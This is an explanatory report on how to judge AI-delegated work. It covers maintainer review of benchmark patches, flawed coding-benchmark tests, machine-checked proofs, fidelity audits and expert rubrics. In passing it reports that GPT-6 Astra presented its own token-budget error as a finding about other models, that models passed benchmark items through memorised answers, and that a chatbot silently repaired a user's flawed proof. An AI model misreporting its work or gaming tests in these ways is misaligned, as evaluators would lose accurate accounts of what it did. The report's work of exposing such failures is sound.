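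METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which patches to merge into a project's code. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The patches came from four versions of Anthropic's Claude and from OpenAI's GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR did not tell them which patches came from an AI.

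Reviewers don't always agree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all 47 years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

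After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, so the average may not hold for other software.

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are functional errors that better tests could catch. A rejection for poor quality means that the tests checked less than the maintainers did. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections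 to basic functional errors.

The mix of reasons for failure changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't solve the problem. Claude 4 Opus's patches were merged only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, though many of its failures shifted from failed tests to poor quality alone. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

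The gap remained when METR used a lower standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores, which suggests that fussy reviewers don't fully explain the gap. Bias against AI is another possible explanation. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of respondents were likely to accept a human's added tests without further explanation once automated checks had passed, compared with 61.5% for an AI's. METR didn't tell its reviewers which patches came from an AI, which should have reduced any such bias, though they could have guessed.

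The main caveat is that the agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after getting comments. METR expects that feedback or better instructions could resolve many of the quality problems. The study therefore measures how often a passing patch is ready as delivered, which is still what an evaluator needs to know when deciding whether to accept it.

Some of the other conditions favoured the agents. METR asked reviewers to ignore missing tests and removed leftover debugging files. But the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one that maintainers would reject. In a small, non-random sample of such patches, covering 27 problems, it found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

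Estimates of what agents can do depend heavily on how their work is judged. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, but about 8 minutes if it means satisfying the maintainers. These figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. According to The Decoder, study co-author Joel Becker said that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months.

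### Evidence from newer models

Models have improved a great deal since METR collected its patches, and newer comparisons measure somewhat different things. The closest to METR's is FrontierCode, for which Lu and colleagues had more than 20 maintainers write criteria for 150 tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion for which a maintainer would refuse to merge it. Other patches receive a weighted score for quality. In June the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In October, on a harder set of tasks, Cognition reported 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

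These scores suggest that the gap between working code and acceptable code persists in models newer than those METR studied. They don't show that maintainers would reject half of such models' everyday work, because they aren't merge rates and Cognition deliberately chose difficult tasks.

One FrontierCode task shows why better tests alone wouldn't be enough. The agent had to send every warning in a program through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings that ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output passes, even though the maintainer had made this mistake a blocker. If someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another.

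Tests can also miss functional errors in security repairs. Of the 353 security patches examined in *SecProbe* (2026), 100 passed the tests, but an expert judged 8 of those incomplete. The expert reviewed a patch only if two ratings by an AI model differed by more than 20 points out of 100, so there may have been other incomplete patches that the expert did not review.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used a natural experiment to study whether higher test scores lead to more accepted work. In June, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 was an increase of 1.4 percentage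 points in the share of patches merged within a week (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3).

This is weaker evidence against test scores than the title suggests. In a sample of 2,019 patches, Hua found that 95% were merged by the developer who wrote them and 90% had no approval from any other account. A merge in this data usually means that the developer was satisfied, often within half an hour. Before Fable 5 came out, about 93% of its future users' patches were already being merged within a week, so a better model could add at most about 7 points. The interval is wide enough to include a gain of more than half that.

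Even if someone thought about a change before merging it, the merge doesn't prove that the code does what its author says. *Merged, Not Measured* re-measured 30 merged performance fixes and found that 18 delivered the improvement on their main workload, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things slower.

### Tests that are too strict or too lenient

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI found many such cases in February when it audited 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, all 138 of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8%, they covered functions that the description didn't mention. The remaining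 5.1% had other faults.

Because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, the audit was likely to find overly strict tests and miss lenient ones, which models would have passed. The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, and there could be more among the rest.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the benchmark's problems or reference fixes, which are public and had evidently been in the training data. The tests for one Django problem require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's output while working on the problem included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around that version. A model may pass such a problem because the answer was in its training data.

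OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, based on their instructions, tests and failed attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the total. In a separate review of the flagged tasks, five engineers examined each one and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the total. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

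The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count, 27.4% of the tasks are broken, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the total. It might have passed them because the tests were lenient, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it had seen the answer.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, written the day after OpenAI's original recommendation, had already reported many of these faults in an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The first two examples below come from OpenAI's February audit, and the other two come from the 100-task audit.

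| Fault | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The test requires a detail that the task leaves open | A fix for the tool pylint must contain a function named `get_annotation` | False rejection |
| The test covers something the task doesn't mention | A fix for one bug in the maths library SymPy must also fix two others | False rejection |
| The test checks too little | Users should be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supply one | False acceptance |
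| The expected result is wrong | An "is not one of" operator must behave like "is one of" | False rejection |

The expected result in the last row is wrong because the project's developers had implemented the operator incorrectly and written tests to match. They later corrected the operator, but the benchmark had copied the old tests.

The audits disagree about which kind of fault is more common. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found mostly lenient tests. Datacurve, which publishes a rival benchmark, had an AI judge re-examine solutions to 30 random tasks and found the opposite. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. OpenAI's engineers considered lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while its agents did so in only 4.1%. These differences probably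 reflect how each auditor chose tasks and what it counted as a fault, so none of the percentages is a good estimate for tests in general.

Developers wrote many of the strict tests for their own patches, so they knew what the functions were called and had no reason to allow for a different solution. The tests become unfair only when somebody uses them to judge other people's patches. A company that reuses its old tests to evaluate an agent's work can easily make the same mistake.

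Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a benchmark score without an audit trail that includes the results of any manual review, the hidden requirements in the tests, the steps taken against leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner tasks, if there are any. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish which SWE-Bench Pro tasks it considered broken, so outsiders can't exclude those tasks and recalculate the scores.

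### Checking the tests before relying on them

METR's *Quality Assurance* describes a procedure for new evaluation tasks that starts with a trial by a person. The tester must be fairly skilled in the field, cannot be the task's author, and gets the same instructions, files and software as the agent. They record their progress and the time it takes, then answer a set of review questions. Someone who tries the task without inside knowledge tends to discover missing files and unstated requirements quickly. For tasks too long to test in full, the tester reads the instructions, explores the files, and describes how they would approach the problem, with hints if needed.

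METR lets a task's author skip the full trial if there is already good evidence that the task is fair, for instance because it was once a homework assignment. The author must still check the scoring by submitting several solutions, ideally a wrong one, a partly correct one and the best one available, and confirming that each gets the expected score. This check is sensible for any test because it takes little time and catches a scoring program that accepts or rejects everything.

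In FrontierCode, by Lu and colleagues, each task's author acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass the tests with a wrong or incomplete solution, which exposes lenient tests. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one, and if it fails, the tests are too strict. Where good solutions differ only in details such as function names, an AI model edits the tests to fit each solution before running them. This makes the tests fairer, but somebody has to check that the model's edits don't let a wrong solution pass.

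The reference solution needs checking too. Cognition's reviewers often found that the code a project had merged mishandled unusual cases, and in 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks the reference solution differs from the merged code.

For the contracts job, a colleague who didn't write the criteria could classify 30 contracts from the instructions alone, and a lawyer could settle any doubtful answers. The company could then use this small spreadsheet of known answers to test its checks, ideally before the agent returns 4,000 rows. It could make one copy in which five renewing contracts are marked "ends", and another in which every entry is correct but the quoted clauses have different line breaks from the files. The checks should reject the first copy and accept the second. A program that looks for an exact match would reject both.

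## Machine-checked proofs

To get a proof that the notice-date program is always right, the company has to state exactly what the program must return for any end date and notice period. The lawyer would settle the rule itself, including what three months' notice means when a term ends on 30 April, instead of working out 20 sample dates. An AI can then write the proof and a small program can check it, so nobody at the company has to understand the proof. The proof is a certificate, which is extra evidence delivered with an answer to make the answer easy to verify.

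### How a proof checker works

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. It has so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lean is both a language for writing such proofs and the software that checks them. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) uses the claim that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n* to try out a system for checking AI-produced research. Lean handles a claim like this in four steps.

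1. Someone, often an AI, translates the claim into a formal statement, such as `∀ n : ℕ, (6 : ℤ) ∣ (n : ℤ)^3 - (n : ℤ)`. This means that for every natural number *n*, 6 divides *n*³ − *n*, with the subtraction done in the integers. The translator has to specify integers because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 is 0.
2. The AI writes a proof. When *n* is 0, the expression is 0, which 6 divides. Going from *n* to *n* + 1 adds 3*n*(*n* + 1), and because either *n* or *n* + 1 is even, that is a multiple of 6. So if the claim holds for one number, it holds for the next.
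3. Lean expands the proof into elementary inferences, including all the algebra that a person would skip.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that Lean's rules allow each inference and that the proof arrives at the statement from step 1. If any inference fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

If the AI had claimed that *n*(*n* + 1) is always a multiple of 4, the kernel would have rejected any proof, since the claim is false when *n* is 1. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses of language models because invented steps do no harm: the checker rejects them and the model has to try again. A correct program may still be rejected if the AI never finds a proof that it works.

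Checking a proof by hand is much slower than checking it by machine. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, and describes how Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of it in 11 days. People already understood the mathematics in that case. But in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and nobody yet understands why the argument works. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, was still more confident in this proof than in any other he had encountered.

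### What the evaluator still has to trust

That confidence depends on the checker, the axioms, the definitions and the statement.

A bug in the checker could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike this year in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the proof, but Breitner has not seen one try without being asked. The usual precaution is to export the proof as plain data and run several independently written checkers on it, since they are unlikely to share a bug. The Lean community did this for the Riemann hypothesis, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026). Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Exporting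 the proof also kept any malicious code in the original files away from the checkers.

Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean proofs need at most three standard ones, but an author can add more, including the statement they were supposed to prove. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and Lean will compile the file with a warning. The evaluator can catch both problems in seconds with `#print axioms`, which lists every unproved assumption a theorem depends on.

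Definitions can be harder to check because they sometimes differ from ordinary usage. Lean gives a value to many expressions that a mathematician would call undefined. For example, the greatest lower bound of an empty set is 0. Suppose a company asks for proof that the shortest notice period among each supplier's renewing contracts is under 90 days, and the formal statement expresses "shortest" as the greatest lower bound. A supplier with no renewing contracts would meet that condition because its shortest notice period would be 0.

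Even with a sound checker and sensible definitions, the proof may correctly prove the wrong statement. Suppose the company wants a program that sorts supplier names, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification. If the specification also requires the output to contain every name in the input and no others, the program can still drop repeated names. The specification has to require that each name appear exactly as often in the output as in the input.

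Such mismatches also happen in real work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 Lean files, or 13%, did not state the theorem that their paper claimed.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had reviewed it before the proof existed. The Lean community put that statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. An evaluator can therefore learn what the proof establishes by reading the short statement and its definitions, without reading the other 17 million lines.

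### Proving that software doesn't crash

Until recently, proofs about software were too expensive for most projects. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem.

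The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Each library already had small test programs for this purpose. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the team automatically turned these tests into formal specifications, so nobody had to write one for each library. Claude then had to prove that no input could make the test program fail.

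Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Testing could never establish this, because the possible 100-byte inputs alone outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. OpenNET reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

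Besides being limited by input size, the guarantee covers only the functions that the test programs call, in the way they call them, and only code compiled for RISC-V chips and running in a mathematical model of Linux. Most computers and phones use other kinds of chip, and the same library compiled for one of those is a different program that needs its own proof. An advantage of working on compiled code is that the evaluator doesn't have to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) makes this point about a similar project for the chips in most PCs.

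The main limit of a machine-checked proof is the property it proves. If the specification only rules out crashes, an image library that turns every photo upside down can still meet it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To rule them out, someone has to write those rules down, though sometimes a published standard already does. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the official zlib standard.

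This also complicates the comparison with seL4. The 20 person-years went into proving that its code does what a detailed specification requires, which is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes. Still, few people would have attempted even the weaker proof by hand for 123 libraries.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model. They work for a company that sells verification, but the examples above support their argument. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate a software toolkit into Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes. The bugs were real, but a proof about the Lean translation doesn't establish that the original code is correct.

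### Comparing the formal statement with the request

Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure, the fidelity audit, for finding such mismatches. They distinguish the claim, in the author's words, from the artefact that a tool runs, such as a formal statement or a statistical script. A reliable tool gives the right result for the artefact, but it has no access to what the author meant.

A Lean proof can match the author's statement without matching the author's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The chatbot silently corrected the mistake and returned a valid Lean proof of the theorem, but the user's original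 proof is still wrong. Bastounis and colleagues point out that if an AI revises a proof until Lean accepts it, repairing the argument counts as success just as translating it does.

They found a similar discrepancy in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. An estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. This doesn't undermine the final theorem, which has its own Lean proof. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's estimate can't rely on Lean for it.

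The fidelity audit fixes its target before anyone looks at the results. The target records the claim word for word, its objects, conditions and conclusion, and whether the argument must also match. If the claim is ambiguous, the target lists every reading, and the auditor may not just pick the easiest to verify. The auditor, who can be an AI, then independently works out which artefact checks which claim and compares this with the original team's account. The auditor doesn't see the team's reasoning, because it might make a bad translation look sensible.

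The auditor next looks for technical tricks such as `sorry`, and translates each artefact literally back into ordinary language. In a trial, this translation revealed a weakness in a MATLAB check of the claim about *n*³ − *n*. The code checked six cases, but the claim that they covered every *n* was in a comment, which MATLAB had not checked.

Perturbation tests change one condition, constant or piece of data at a time and run the check again. For example, the auditor could change "at least −1" to "at least −2" in the claim about *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. The expression is −9 when *x* is −2, so the proof should fail. If it still passes, the formal statement probably doesn't contain the condition. A failure is weaker evidence, because a small edit can break a proof for unrelated reasons.

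The auditor records every mismatch and proposes one of five verdicts for each claim: the artefact is faithful, it proves the claim by a different argument, it establishes a different statement, the question is undecided, or the claim remains unproved. A person then decides what to do about the mismatches. Another claim in the trial, that the largest value of *xe*^−*x* for non-negative *x* is 0.37, shows why a person is needed. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679. Lean disproved the claim that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proved that it rounds to 0.37, but only the author knows which they meant.

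Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can settle all such questions. The audit may still catch many ordinary mistakes, but nobody knows how many. Eigner and colleagues ran the tools on two short claims without running the audit. The same AI wrote the code for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way three times.

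### What other tools establish

Much delegated work relies on calculations that no proof checker has examined. Eigner and colleagues compare what verdicts from five kinds of tool do and do not establish.

| Tool | What a pass establishes | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, such as Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms | That this is the statement the author meant |
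| Symbolic algebra, such as Wolfram Language | An identity or decision holds under the stated assumptions | A general result, if the tool checked only particular cases |
| Numerical software, such as MATLAB | The numbers are right within a stated tolerance | Cases near the tolerance, or that the problem was set up correctly |
| Statistical software, such as R | The estimates and tests are right for the data and model supplied | That these are the data, model and test the author specified |
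| Physical simulation, such as COMSOL | The solution fits a simplified, discrete version of the model | That the model, parameters and grid are the ones specified |

Suppose the head of purchasing asks an agent whether one supplier delivers late more often than another, and the agent leaves out December deliveries. R will compute the result correctly, and rerunning the analysis in Python will give the same answer. This confirms the arithmetic but not the decision to exclude December. To avoid overstating what a tool has shown, Eigner and colleagues reserve "proved" for general proofs and exact certificates, and use phrases such as "checked on examples" or "numerically supported" for weaker evidence.

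### Which work can be specified this way

Proof suits work for which someone can say exactly what counts as a correct result for every possible input. This includes much of mathematics, and programs that sort data, calculate dates, compress files or enforce access rules. Proof is most useful when there are too many inputs to check one by one. A program can check directly whether 4,000 quotations appear in 4,000 files, so that task doesn't need a proof.

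Eigner and colleagues consider that tools only partly cover most results in statistics, simulation and differential equations, because they can usually supply strong numerical evidence but no exact proof. Claims about the world also need data, since a proof about a model of delivery times doesn't show that real lorries behave like the model.

Other work has no formal specification that captures the request. Nobody can define in Lean what makes a letter persuasive or a market analysis useful, and even with a formal rule for renewal clauses, someone would still have to decide what a badly drafted sentence means. In the contracts job, a proof could guarantee that the program calculates the right notice date from any end date and notice period it receives. But if the agent overlooks an amendment that changed the notice period from three months to six, the program will return a date three months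 too late.

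## Expert grading of open-ended work

Suppose the head of purchasing asks the agent for a two-page memo on whether to renew a warehouse-cleaning contract that costs $120,000 a year. A program can check the memo's figures, but not whether the recommendation makes sense or whether the memo leaves out something she needs to know. An experienced buyer can judge both. The buyer might score the memo against a rubric or compare it with one a professional wrote for a similar decision.

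### How experts build a rubric

*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes APEX, a benchmark of 400 tasks from investment banking, management consulting, law and medicine. The 137 experts who worked on it averaged more than seven years' experience in their industries and drew the tasks from their daily work. After a reviewer approved a task, its author wrote a rubric, which a reviewer also checked. Each criterion in a rubric is a specific claim about the response that a grader can mark as pass or fail without referring to the other criteria.

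In one banking task, the investment firm TPG is considering buying a European wholesaler of heating and air-conditioning supplies. The response must use a spreadsheet model to work out what investors would earn if TPG sold the business in the 2028 financial year or a year later. The rubric has ten criteria, five for each date. These are the five for 2028:

| The response must calculate | Correct value | Accepted range |
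|---|---|---|
| The investors' annual return | 29.79% | 29.49% to 30.09% |
| How many times over the investors get their money back | 2.84 | 2.81 to 2.87 |
| The fund manager's share of the profit | $16.671 million | $16.505 million to $16.838 million |
| The share of the value created that comes from higher earnings | 17.64% | 17.46% to 17.81% |
| The share that comes from selling at a higher multiple of earnings | 73.88% | 73.14% to 74.62% |

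All ten criteria count equally, so a response that meets nine scores 90%. They are easy to mark, but one error can make a response fail several of them. Money that grows by 29.79% a year for four years multiplies 2.84 times, so a response that gets the investors' proceeds wrong will usually fail both of the first two criteria. A response that overlooks the task's instruction to assume that payroll grows by 7% a year instead of 5% could easily fail all ten.

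The rubric also leaves out a tradeoff TPG would probably want to know about. Selling in 2028 gives a higher annual return, but waiting a year gives a higher total return, 3.35 times the investment. The task asks only for the calculations, so a response can get full marks without mentioning this tradeoff.

Other rubrics distinguish essential criteria from optional ones. Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, tested agents on 322 jobs that human freelancers had already completed for paying clients. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, experts wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labeled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall. Any job that failed a critical criterion counted as incomplete. FrontierCode treats its maintainers' blockers the same way.

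### A high score on an unusable memo

An expert might write the following rubric for the cleaning contract. The memo does well on everything except the notice date, which it gives as 31 October although the contract requires notice by 30 September.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct last date for notice | 3 | No |
| Gives the correct annual cost | 3 | Yes |
| Compares the price with at least two current quotes | 4 | Yes |
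| Summarises complaints about the supplier | 3 | Yes |
| Makes a recommendation that follows from the evidence | 4 | Yes |
| Explains how to give notice | 2 | Yes |
| Fits on two pages | 1 | Yes |

The memo earns 17 of 20 points, or 85%. If the head of purchasing agrees that the company should leave and gives notice in mid-October, the company will owe another $120,000.

Giving the date more weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the expert raises its weight to 17, as much as everything else combined. The memo now scores 50%, but so would a memo that contained only the correct date. A weighted score lets strengths offset weaknesses, but good analysis can't make up for a missed deadline. The evaluator should therefore check the essential criteria first and reject the memo if it fails any of them. The weighted score is still useful for comparing memos that pass and for deciding what to improve.

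Graders need expertise to know what is essential in an answer, because the requester may not think to ask for it. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, describes Anna, who asked whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, which is that owners must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. But it didn't mention that, because Anna had moved out in August 2024, she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. The answer would get full marks under a rubric based only on her question. A tax adviser would probably add the deadline, though two advisers might disagree about whether it was essential, since it would matter only if the January sale slipped by seven months.

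An expert can also make too many criteria essential. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an output meets, and these mistakes are independent, the grader will reject about 6% of good outputs when the rubric has three essential criteria and 26% when it has 15.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, used rubrics to test whether models could do its staff's work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

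*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even when given many examples of Epoch AI's style, whereas a human designer made a clean, simple chart.

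A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job, because the items a model meets may be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out. Epoch AI sets the threshold for automating a task at 100%, since anything less leaves a person to find and fix the mistakes. Hong and colleagues write that if a human had submitted any of these outputs, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

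GPT-6 Astra made one of the mistakes in a pilot experiment in which it evaluated other models. It set their output token budget so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

This kind of mistake can badly distort a result. Suppose a model is right in 80% of the runs it finishes. If the budget cuts off 22% of its runs and the experimenter counts those as failures, the model appears to succeed only 62% of the time. An evaluator who reads only the report might give credit for the experiment, the results and the conclusion. To find the flaw, they have to look at the runs and ask why so many have no answer. Someone then has to repeat the experiment with a larger budget, because rewriting the report can't recover the missing answers.

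Epoch AI tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre, so an organisation with a lower standard might have accepted that work.

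Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% but completed no task to standard, which is possible because an output must meet every criterion. Suppose a task has 15 criteria, about the average in APEX, and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest. It will meet all 15 only about once in 20 attempts. With a 65% chance on each criterion, it will do so about once in 640 attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need a 95.5% chance on each. Real failures tend to cluster in the same outputs, so more outputs are free of failures than this calculation implies, but a high average can still go with very few acceptable results.

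The choice of tasks also makes the results look somewhat worse. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If it keeps dropping tasks that models can already do well, no model will ever pass many of the remaining ones.

### Deciding whether a client would accept the work

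*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's work with a professional's. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues tried writing a detailed rubric for each project but found that this often wasn't enough, because a deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

They collected 240 projects, mostly by paying freelancers for samples of past work. Each includes the brief, any files needed for the job, and the professional's deliverable. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An evaluator reads the brief, opens both deliverables and chooses one of three verdicts:

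- The agent's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
- It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
- It meets that standard and is better overall than the professional's work.

Three evaluators judge each deliverable independently and explain their verdicts in writing, and the majority decides. The instruction to think like a reasonable client discourages them from relying on their own taste.

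With this method, nobody has to write down every convention of good architecture or animation, because the professional's work already follows most of them. But it makes one freelancer's work the standard. The evaluators also know which deliverable is the professional's, which could bias them in its favour. METR reduced this risk in its study of patches by not telling the maintainers which patches were AI-written.

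The method also requires a professional to have already done the job, which defeats the purpose of delegating it. A company can avoid this problem by testing the agent on old jobs first. If the purchasing department has ten memos from past years, it can give the agent the same files its staff had and compare the agent's memos with theirs before trusting it with a new contract.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. Mazeika and colleagues analysed the reasons evaluators gave in about 400 evaluations. A deliverable could have several faults. Of the deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, such as childlike drawings made of basic shapes, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Another 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house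 that looked different from one view to the next. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, gives the example of an agent that had to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a ring. The agent ignored the picture and submitted two new ones, which looked amateurish and showed two different rings.

A program could have caught some of these failures by opening every file and checking each video's length. That would have left the experts more time for the deliverables that needed their judgment.

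Agents have since improved a great deal. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. According to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, compared with about 21.3% for its Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the improvement up to July probably came from a better setup. Agents had up to 24 hours for each project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each deliverable so that the first could revise it.

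Even 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can replace two in five freelancers, partly because the benchmark leaves out projects that involve working with a client or a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks like the benchmark's are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

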